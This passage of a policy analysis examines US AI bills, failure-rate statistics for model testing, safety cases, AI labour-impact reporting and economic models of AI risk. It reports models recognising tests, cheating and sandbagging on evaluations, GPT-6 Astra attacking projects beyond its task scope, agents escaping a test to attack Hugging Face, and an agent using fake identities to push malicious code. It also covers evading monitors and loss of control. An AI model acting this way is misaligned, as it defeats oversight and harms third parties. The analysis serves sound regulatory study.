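The most useful part of Warner's bill may be its test-bed. Companies that run power grids or water systems, and those that make their software, could use it to try a new model against their own systems before its public release. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this sort of resilience measure. The test-bed could reduce harm even if the developer changed nothing, because the likely victims would have three weeks to find and repair weaknesses.

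Neither bill has made much progress. King & Spalding thought Warner's was unlikely to pass in its existing form before the end of the session. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on theirs, citing "rogue AI agent swarms" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Speaker signalled that the House would not act before the midterm elections, and President Trump dismissed talk of an AI takeover as a hoax. Other legislators wanted to go much further. Later that month, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported on one such proposal.

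### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the Department of Energy runs a model n times independently and never sees a certain kind of failure. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, so the department solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n for large n.

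After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests alone cannot show that. At 0.1%, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures.

For many of System A's failures this is acceptable. Suppose A pays invoices and sends one payment in a thousand to the wrong supplier. If the average payment is $400, a million payments would include 1,000 errors, totaling $400,000. Banks could recover some of the money and insurance could cover the rest. The developer would also learn of the flaw from the first few complaints and could fix it before most of those errors happened.

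The same bound is far too loose for an irreversible failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after 1,000 uses and 95% after 3,000. To be confident of no more than one expected failure in a million uses, a regulator would need 3 million clean runs. A system like B, running as thousands of copies, might take a million consequential actions in an afternoon.

Long tests are also expensive. In late 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company network. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that rate, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and take 19 days with 100 copies running at once, which is nearly all the time Warner's bill allows. Three million runs would cost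 about $500 million. Short question-and-answer tests are much cheaper, but many of the most important failures would appear only in long tasks.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If testers reword ten scenarios 300 times each, they have something closer to ten tests than 3,000, and ten tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate. Red-teamers improve on random sampling by choosing the cases most likely to go wrong. If they find no failures, the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower than the bound suggests, at least for the kinds of failure they thought of.

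### Models that recognise a test

Another assumption is that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If it can tell the two apart and behaves better when tested, even three million clean runs would show only that it rarely fails in tests.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed case of sabotage. The models did little better than chance at telling ordinary test runs from real use, which suggests the simulation was realistic. But when the researchers asked them directly, the models could pick out the scenarios designed to tempt them into sabotage, where realism matters most.

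*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a preprint on weaknesses in AI governance, cites research in which models detected tests with up to 80% accuracy. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily use that knowledge to deceive anyone. However, UK AISI says it can't rule out that awareness of being tested affected the results of its sabotage tests, and it has tried only a limited number of scenarios.

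Recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better. In September, AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra in which the model attacked simulated software projects outside the scope of its task. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. It still occasionally attacked after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the scope clearly.

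AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. It considered the main limitation to be that Astra had noticed it was in a simulation, which might be part of why it attacked. AISI still thought the model might attempt the same thing elsewhere.

A small test can also easily miss a problem. If Sol's true rate was 6.3%, 20 runs would have found nothing about a quarter of the time.

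Cheating can also distort test results. AISI found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, such as by searching for answers online. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Undetected cheating may make a model appear more capable than it is, while deliberate underperformance makes it appear less capable. Testers can detect some of both behaviors by reading the transcripts, but a regulator who sees only the final score cannot tell whether it is too high or too low.

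### When a test causes the harm

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began as an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities. The test included an unreleased prototype, and OpenAI had intentionally left some safeguards off (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face and at least one other site. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. Hundreds of agents had coordinated the attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

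Like OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had tests go wrong. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the environment connected to the internet. Around the same time, an agent in an AISI test tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that the agent used fake online identities to try to get the code accepted. AISI then reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of the runs, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*.

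These failures share a cause that is hard to remove. To find the limits of what a model can do, testers have to switch off its safeguards and give it realistic tools, and both make an escape more damaging. A company, its rival and a government institute all had failures within a few weeks, so bad management at one company can't fully explain them.

The victims could at least recover from this harm, and the incidents gave developers and AISI reason to tighten security. With System B, the test itself could be the irreversible failure. S. 2938 directs the Department of Energy to recommend containment measures "informed by testing data", which puts containment after the tests that might need it. A better bill would set minimum standards for isolating a system before anyone tests it. Warner's bill would need them too, since copying a model's weights to the NSA creates a second place from which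 thieves, or the model itself, might take them.

### Early warnings

Even when no test ends in catastrophe, testers can learn something useful by looking for the abilities a system would need to escape control, such as breaking out of a sandbox, hiding what it can do or improving another AI system. Finding such an ability can take far fewer trials, because one genuine success proves that a model has it, although thousands of failures don't prove that the model lacks it.

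Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building its network test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI had not planted a route for an attacker, so the model had to do its own security research. Twelve successes leave no serious doubt that the model has this ability, even though AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error made the attack easier than intended.

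The same test shows why warnings may come too late. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved the network in every run it completed, with no generation in between that succeeded one time in five. AISI also published the result about three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. That delay matters less for a public model with safeguards than it would for System B, which could have designed its successor in the meantime.

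Early warnings are valuable only if someone has decided in advance what to do about them. S. 2938 would send red-teaming results to officials and Congress, but it doesn't make any result a reason to stop.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to produce one. Under S. 2938, the developer could go ahead unless government testers found a danger. If a safety case were compulsory, the developer would have to show that the danger was acceptably small, and a weak argument would be enough reason to refuse permission.

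A developer could argue that its system is unable to cause the harm even when it tries. Testing that claim takes a few hundred attempts by experts to bring out the ability, rather than millions of random runs. The developer could also argue that outside controls would catch a failure. Suppose 3,000 clean runs put the failure rate below 0.1%, and a separate monitor misses one failure in a hundred. If the system's failures and the monitor's misses are unrelated, the bound on uncaught failures drops to 0.001%, or ten in a million uses. But they may well be related, since a system that deceives its operators is most likely to misbehave where the monitor is weakest.

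Finally, the developer could argue that the system would not try to cause harm, whatever its abilities. This is the hardest claim to support, because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence when the system can tell it is being tested.

A developer could probably write a convincing case against loss of control for System A, based mostly on what A cannot do and on the limited access each customer gives it. It could not argue that System B is incapable of causing loss of control. The developer's monitors would probably be less capable than B, and its claims about B's intentions would rest on the least reliable tests. A compulsory safety case would therefore work much like a ban on B until research produced better evidence.

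People who think the risk is speculative will object that nobody can prove a negative. They have a point, and requiring proof of safety for every conceivable harm would stop useful AI as well. But the objection is weaker if the requirement applies only to irreversible harms, since waiting until after they happen is not an option. Altman and Brockman accepted a version of this in the capability thresholds they proposed in November.

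A company writing its own safety case has an incentive to leave out unfavourable facts, so the regulator would need people who can find flaws in the case and the power to reject it. AISI has skilled testers, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that it cannot compel disclosure or block a release. S. 2938 would let the Department of Energy recommend licences, and Congress could make a safety case a condition of getting one.

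### When testing must begin for each system

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| First tests | On a nearly finished version, before sale | On its predecessor, before B's training starts, then throughout training |
| Main dangers | Misuse by customers, hijacking by outsiders, actions beyond the task | Hiding abilities, escaping supervision, building a successor |
| Test environment | A realistic copy of a customer's network | An isolated facility that treats B as a possible attacker |
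| What good results permit | Sale, with monitoring | The next stage of training or a limited internal use |

Red-teaming suits System A because most of the flaws it finds can be fixed without abandoning the product. In 2025, government testers from CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined these flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent, and could then take control of the computer about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

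Repeated testing can also improve safeguards without making them perfect. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's red team took to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Every system remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

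System A's testers should therefore start several weeks before sale, which the EU's rules on testing before release already make sensible, and test again after each major update. Monitoring real use would add evidence that no laboratory could afford to produce. If auditors checked a million uses and found no case of a particular failure, the upper bound on its rate would fall to three in a million.

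Red teams can't test for one of the incidents in S. 2938, the erosion of healthy labour markets. Testers can measure how many office tasks A performs, how well and at what cost, but not whether thousands of employers will respond by cutting staff, retraining them or taking on more work, so a government would need different evidence for that.

Testing System B only once it is finished would be too late, even if it were never released, because human testers might by then be unable to tell whether its answers were right or whether it was performing at its best. They should start with a system they still understand, measuring how much AI research System A or an early version of System B can do and whether existing controls would still work if that ability grew. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside companies, partly to cover models intended only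 for internal use. These evaluators could judge whether present methods would still work on models three, six and twelve months ahead, though they would need expertise comparable to that of senior researchers in the field.

During B's training, the developer would pause at agreed points for tests and continue only if the results supported its safety case. Before B did any work, testers would check that it could not reach outside networks or change its own monitoring. Its first tasks would be small and reversible, such as checking a proof, and would not include designing a successor.

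Warner's bill requires none of this for B, because its 21-day rule starts from a planned market release. S. 2938 comes closer because it counts as a developer anyone who takes steps to start a covered training run, so the department could plausibly demand information about B at that stage. B's developer might reply that a purely internal system is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the bill's definition requires. The bill also sets no date by which testing must begin, and it defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. B could therefore work on its successor while the department was still arranging the first test.

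Congress could close part of this gap by extending "deploy" to cover a developer's own use of a model for AI research. The bar on deployment would then apply before the developer used B for that research. But once the developer had joined the programme and handed over its materials, it could still switch B on, however badly the tests had gone, unless Congress also gave the department the power to refuse.

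## Rules for jobs and income: the Great American AI Act draft

To protect workers, a government needs information from employers, which red-teaming can't supply, and may need a new way to pay people who lose their income. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers these matters and catastrophic risk in separate parts. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text for comment that had not yet been formally introduced. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* calls it the most serious bipartisan attempt so far at a comprehensive AI law.

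The draft is 269 pages long and has four titles, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The first covers frontier AI and the second covers the workforce. Of the other two, one covers cybersecurity and the other covers research and international cooperation.

### The frontier title

The frontier title resembles the state laws. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and has no category for superintelligence. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors. Those with more than $50 million would have to report serious incidents and publish a report with each new model. A company below $50 million would have no duties, so a laboratory funded by investors and with little revenue could build System B without telling anyone. The state laws at least require such a company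 to report incidents.

In other respects the draft is stricter than state laws. Any loss of control counts as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would clearly have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face within 15 days. The auditors would visit twice a year and judge both whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company had followed it. If new capabilities invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell CAISI. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

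The developer could reject the auditor's advice. It would have to describe the corrective actions it had taken, "if any". The draft also requires CAISI to set up a channel for reports on the risks of internal use, but doesn't specify how often a developer must submit these reports. The state laws set a default of every three months.

Under the draft's most unusual provision, auditors would accept a developer's safety measures if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Economists have studied what this kind of cost-benefit test implies when one of the possible harms is extinction.

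### The workforce title

The draft's workforce title mostly pays for information. The Labor Department would set up a research hub within 90 days and choose at least 15 occupations for detailed forecasts. Each forecast would give a range for employment two, four and eight years ahead, and the department would later publish a score for the forecast's accuracy. The Census Bureau would try to track which jobs people move to when they leave an occupation that AI affects. Federal surveys would include more questions about how people use AI at work.

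The draft would commission a study of a possible Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program, which could offer credits for retraining or education. The draft itself would not pay any displaced worker. The study would have to determine how officials could quickly decide whether someone had lost a job because of AI, what evidence they should accept, and whether workers should apply individually or in groups. It would draw on trade adjustment assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost jobs to imports. A separate report would examine unemployment insurance, benefits that workers keep when they change employers, and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay someone loses by taking a lower-paid job.

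These are the right questions, but the schedule is slow. The study would be due two years after enactment, and Congress would then have to pass another law before anyone received money. If the draft had become law in January 2027, the study would have been due in January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

The draft authorises only about $54 million over five years for labour data, forecasts and the assistance study, compared with $300 million over three years for CAISI.

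### State laws and the split in Congress

For three years, the draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still regulate what happens once a developer deploys one. The ban would probably displace much of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, although a state could keep rules on how employers use System A. Most people would say System B is still in development, so states would lose power over the more dangerous system. However, the section on state law defines deployment as making a model "available for use", without mentioning outsiders, so a court could decide that B's developer had deployed it and that states could therefore regulate it.

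DLA Piper reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would have Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as fraud and children's safety to the states.

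On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier part of the draft separately, as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes audits, incident reports and a national standard, but no measures for workers. The new bill also gives the government a power that the draft lacked. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the government could issue an emergency order restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

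The bill went to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), Obernolte said in November that House Republicans hoped to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. It would also let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she had not released the full text as of 29 November.

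Separating the subjects therefore helped only the frontier rules, which got a bill number, an emergency power and a debate over their wording, while the workforce title stayed in the June draft. The labour statistics provisions did not have to wait, because Congress could pass them alone, and they would be much less controversial than limits on state law.

### Why impact reporting starts with employers

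The developer of System A knows who its customers are, how much they use A and roughly what they ask it to do, but not what happens to their staff. Suppose a bank has 900 analysts when it buys A and 600 a year later. It laid off 80, moved 100 to other work and didn't replace 120 who retired or resigned. To the developer, this bank could look the same as one that kept all 900 and gave them more to do. Only the bank's personnel records show the difference, and even those don't show how many analysts it would have hired without A.

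The U.S. House of Representatives draft would get some of this information by changing the notices that large employers must already give before mass layoffs. If AI was a substantial factor, the employer would have to say so, describe the AI and how it was used, give a good-faith estimate of the share of job losses it caused, and list any retraining offered.

The bank in the example would report nothing. Federal law generally counts job cuts as a mass layoff only if they affect 500 or more workers at one site, or 50 or more who make up at least a third of the workforce there. The bank's 80 job cuts out of 900 are too few, and its 120 unfilled jobs are not layoffs.

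Senators Warner and Hawley proposed a better measure in the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act of November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter on AI-related layoffs and hiring, positions they left unfilled because of AI, and workers they were retraining. The bank would have to report the 120 as well as the 80, if it accepted that AI was the reason. A draft from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also has a title on reporting AI's effects on jobs, with sections on enforcement and on companies that aren't publicly traded.

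The weak point of all these proposals is the difficulty of knowing which job cuts AI caused. A company may blame AI for cuts that followed a bad year to look modern to investors, while another may call the same cuts "restructuring" to avoid angry headlines. Officials could check the totals without relying on companies' explanations by comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times, but they would need payroll data from employers and usage data from developers. The June draft invites AI companies and their customers to share usage data, and bars the government from using it for enforcement or antitrust cases. That restriction should make companies more candid, though those with embarrassing figures may still withhold them.

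Capability reports and impact reports therefore need different authors and recipients, because an agency that understands model weights has no special skill in counting jobs. This is a practical reason to separate the two kinds of rule, even if superintelligence never arrives.

### Who would pay, and for what

Several proposals deal only with the economy. In April 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced a bill for a commission to study how AI is changing the economy and recommend policies (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers*, 2026). A more immediate plan from Sen. Mark Warner's office, *A Framework for America's AI Future*, puts a National Workforce Transition Fund in one bill and the testing of frontier models in another. The fund would pay for training accounts, tuition and grants to employers that keep or redeploy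 staff.

The draft would raise the money by suspending a tax break on AI data centres for five years. The break, bonus depreciation, lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment immediately instead of over several years. At a 21% tax rate, a company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $210 million in the first year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save only $42 million in the first year. The Treasury would therefore collect an extra $168 million that year, but give it back over the next four. That suits a temporary retraining fund, but it couldn't support people whose work never came back.

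Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed a sovereign wealth fund in S. 4825. Such a fund holds shares or other assets for the public, so that people who no longer earn wages can still receive income as owners. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund since 1982. A dividend for everyone is a good way to share the gains from AI, but it would be expensive as a way to help the people AI hurts most. At a 4% return, a fund would need $8.5 trillion to pay 340 million Americans $1,000 a year. By comparison, it would need $1.25 trillion to replace a $50,000 salary for each of a million displaced clerks.

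OpenAI also supports a public wealth fund. Its paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggests moving some of the tax burden from wages to capital, trying a 32-hour week without a pay cut, and expanding benefits automatically when measures of job loss pass a set level. The last idea is the most useful, because benefits could expand during a crisis without waiting for Congress to act. It depends on the statistics in the June draft, because the expansion can't be triggered unless job losses are measured.

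Critics such as Leicht suspected that the paper was meant to distract from weak support for regulation. OpenAI's motives don't make the ideas bad, but a wealth fund creates a conflict of interest for the government. If the fund owned 10% of System B's developer and the company was worth $2 trillion, an order to switch B off could cost the public a large part of $200 billion. An independent manager and a broad portfolio would reduce the temptation to delay such an order but not remove it, because a fund meant to share the gains from AI has to own a good deal of AI.

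### How fast to adopt a technology that may do irreversible harm

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, studied the pace of adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but it may be dangerous. If a disaster reveals the danger, sectors that use the new technology suffer damage, and some cannot switch back to the old one. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

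In a simplified version, suppose the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous and, if it is, a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. The risk in the first year is about 2%. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8% by Bayes' rule, and the yearly risk falls to 0.8%.

A sector should adopt AI when the benefit of a year's use is greater than that year's risk of disaster multiplied by the damage a disaster would do. If the damage would be 20 times the yearly benefit, the expected loss in the first year is 0.4 times the benefit, and the sector should start at once. If the damage would be 100 times the benefit, the expected loss is twice the benefit, and the sector should wait about eight years. At 1,000 times, it should wait about 32 years. Adoption should therefore be gradual, and the sectors that could suffer the worst irreversible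 harm should adopt last.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. Irreversible harm continues for years, and if it is proportional to the technology's power, it grows as the technology improves. Suppose the damage starts at four times the yearly benefit, and people discount the future at 5% a year. With 1% growth, the total damage is worth 4/(0.05 − 0.01), or 100 times the yearly benefit. With 3% growth, it is worth 200 times the yearly benefit, and the best length of time to wait before adopting the technology rises from about 8 years to about 16.

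Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too early, because they receive the benefit while other people bear much of the damage. A uniform tax on the technology helps but generally isn't enough, since it slows harmless uses as much as dangerous ones. The model supports separate rules for separate uses, based on whether people could undo the harm. That favours allowing System A in most offices early, but keeping any system out of unsupervised AI research until much later, because a mistake there could affect every other sector.

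The model is less useful for System B itself because it assumes that society survives the disaster and can act on what it learns. Years of safe experience with A would also be weak evidence about B, which is a new system with new abilities. B would need its own starting estimate of the chance that it is dangerous, probably a higher one than A's.

### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for economic growth. In *The AI Dilemma* (2023), his simplest model makes these assumptions:

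- while people use AI, consumption per person grows by 10% a year;
- each year of use carries a 1% risk of human extinction, which has a value of zero;
- people choose how many years, T, to use AI, and after that both the growth and the risk stop;
- a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If consumption starts at 1, wellbeing is 6 + ln c, which becomes 6 + 0.1T after T years of growth. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.01T), so people should choose T to maximise

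e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T).

One more year adds 0.1 to wellbeing and carries a 1% risk of losing everything people already have. The gain equals the expected loss when 0.1 = 0.01 × (6 + 0.1T), which gives T = 40. After 40 years people would be about 55 times richer, and there would be a 33% chance that everyone was dead.

With stronger risk aversion, extra consumption loses its value faster. Jones uses a standard measure of risk aversion on which log utility scores 1. At a score of 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption, so it stays below 7 however rich people become. Under the same calculation, it is now best to stop after about four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk of extinction is 4.4%. After that, the gains in wellbeing are too small to justify the added risk.

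The best choice is only slightly better than never using AI. It raises expected wellbeing from 6 to 6.7 under log utility, and from 6 to 6.08 under the stronger aversion. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, never using AI is best in both versions. Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%, so the model is better for showing which factors matter than for setting policy. Jones also finds that people should accept considerably more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

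Jones treats AI as one technology that brings both growth and risk. Splitting it in two strengthens the case for separate rules. Suppose System A gives 10% growth with a 0.1% yearly risk, while System B gives 20% growth with a 2% risk. These figures are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact values. At the start, a year of A is worth 0.1 − 0.001 × 6 = 0.094, and a year of B is worth 0.2 − 0.02 × 6 = 0.08. Both are better than no AI, but A is better than B because B's extra growth doesn't make up for its extra risk.

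Auditors applying the June draft's standard would miss this, because they would check whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk, and B's do. A better standard would also require them to check whether a safer system could provide most of the same benefits. If A could do most of the work of curing diseases, under the direction of human scientists, there would be little reason to build B. If only B could do it, the case for B would be much stronger. People who disagree about superintelligence should probably argue about which of these is true.

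Neither model covers jobs in much detail. Jones assumes everyone has the same consumption, so a clerk who loses her salary to System A shares equally in the 10% growth. Real clerks would share in it only if wages, taxes or a fund passed the money on.

### Whether either set of rules can wait

The evidence doesn't show that mass unemployment is already here, which could be a reasonable ground for Congress to deal with incomes first. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. They did find signs that employers had slowed their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into those occupations. The rate at which these young people started such jobs had fallen by about 14%, a result that was only just statistically significant.

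Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but outside researchers had seen a similar pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, used payroll records and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Interest rates and a slump in technology hiring could explain part of the difference, although the researchers tried to rule this out by comparing workers within the same firms.

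On this evidence, better statistics are needed now, while large new income programmes can wait a little. The damage so far seems to be in jobs that employers never advertised, which layoff notices don't record. Statisticians also need figures from before a shock to measure its effects, so the Census Bureau should start its new series on job changes before System A goes on sale. The assistance programme should also be in law before anyone needs it, even if it pays out nothing at first.

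The same evidence doesn't support delaying safety rules until AI has visibly changed the economy. Economists looked for a rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI and found none, but a few months later, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Slow adoption is enough to explain the economists' finding, but the attack didn't depend on employers adopting the agents.

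The best argument for choosing an order is that Congress has limited time. If it can pass only one of the two, it should pass the frontier rules, because extinction is irreversible, whereas a clerk who loses a job can still be compensated two years later. But the choice is partly artificial, since the statistics cost little and don't require agreement about superintelligence.

### If System B is not under human control

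Economic rules fit System A well because they depend on employers, tax offices and courts, which would all still work normally while A was in use. These rules are harder to apply to System B, even if its developer keeps full control of it.

| Measure | System A | System B, controlled | System B, uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' reports on jobs | Useful but incomplete | Miss most effects | Too late to help |
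| Retraining | Helps if other work remains | May prepare people for jobs B can do | Little use |
| Wealth fund | Shares some of the profits | Could replace lost wages | Depends on whether anyone can enforce ownership |
| Outside audits | Find weak safeguards | May reveal that B exists | Useful only beforehand |
| Emergency order | Can stop sales or use | Can stop internal use | Works only if someone can switch B off |

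Suppose the developer never sold B but used it to design better software, drugs and machines, which it sold under its own name. Rival firms would lose customers and lay off staff. They would have no AI of their own to report, and might not know that they were competing with one. Impact reports would show only ordinary business failures. A wealth fund would work better here because it only has to own part of the company making the money and doesn't have to trace lost jobs to a cause.

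That advantage disappears if B escapes human control. A share is a legal claim on a company's profits, which has value only while the company can direct what B produces and a court can make the company pay. Unemployment benefits also depend on a government that can collect taxes. If B took over computers, factories or banks for its own purposes, a fund that owned the entire developer could still have nothing to distribute.

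Passive loss of control is a less obvious case. People might let B run the company, then its suppliers, then parts of the government, because it did the work better than they did. Taxes and dividends could continue and even grow, so the economic rules would seem to be working. Because the payments kept most people comfortable, voters might have less reason to ask who was making the decisions.

Of the measures in the table, only the audits and the emergency order could prevent any of this, and only if they came early. Under the June draft, the auditor must report within seven days of deciding that a developer's safeguards are no longer adequate. But the draft doesn't require the developer to tell the auditor when it first switches B on.

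## The US bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it a crime to build superintelligence, whereas an emergency order can stop a dangerous system only after someone has built it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also defines superintelligence but would only have officials plan for it.

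The Sanders–Casar bill has one set of rules for superintelligence and another for the systems below it. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would temporarily pause work on other models whose training took 10^25 operations or more, and companies would later need federal approval for them. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce both sets of rules. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action that dissolves a company and permanently ends its business.

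### How the definition changed in September

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, published a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with their announcement. It gives two ways for a system to count as superintelligent. The first is to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or to be easy to modify so that it does. The second is to be able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

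The press release that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office issued the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, used different words. It describes a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence", could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quoted the release, while MeriTalk reported both versions, so readers of the two articles could get different ideas of what the bill would ban.

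The text introduced on 23 September is narrower than the summary. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' release from the same day, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, also uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead of the summary's "match or exceed" and "a broad range". Neither account mentions systems that someone could easily modify.

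AGI need only match humans, so the ban on superintelligence described in the summary would have banned AGI too. Because of these small changes, an AGI that only matches humans is legal under the introduced text once the pause ends and the department approves it.

### Which systems each test covers

The result of the first test depends on which humans the system is compared with. Suppose testers give System A 100 office tasks from accounting, law, programming and other fields. A would easily beat an average adult, who would fail most of the tasks. It would beat a typical professional in each field on about half of them, and the best professionals on hardly any. "Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of any of these three groups. Bostrom's 1998 definition avoids this ambiguity by requiring a system to far surpass the best human brains.

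Counting domains is also awkward. A system might be far better than any human at hacking, persuasion and AI research but poor at remembering what it learned last week or interpreting a video. If a court divided cognition into ten domains and found the system superhuman in five, the system would not exceed humans in "most" domains, even though those five might make it extremely dangerous.

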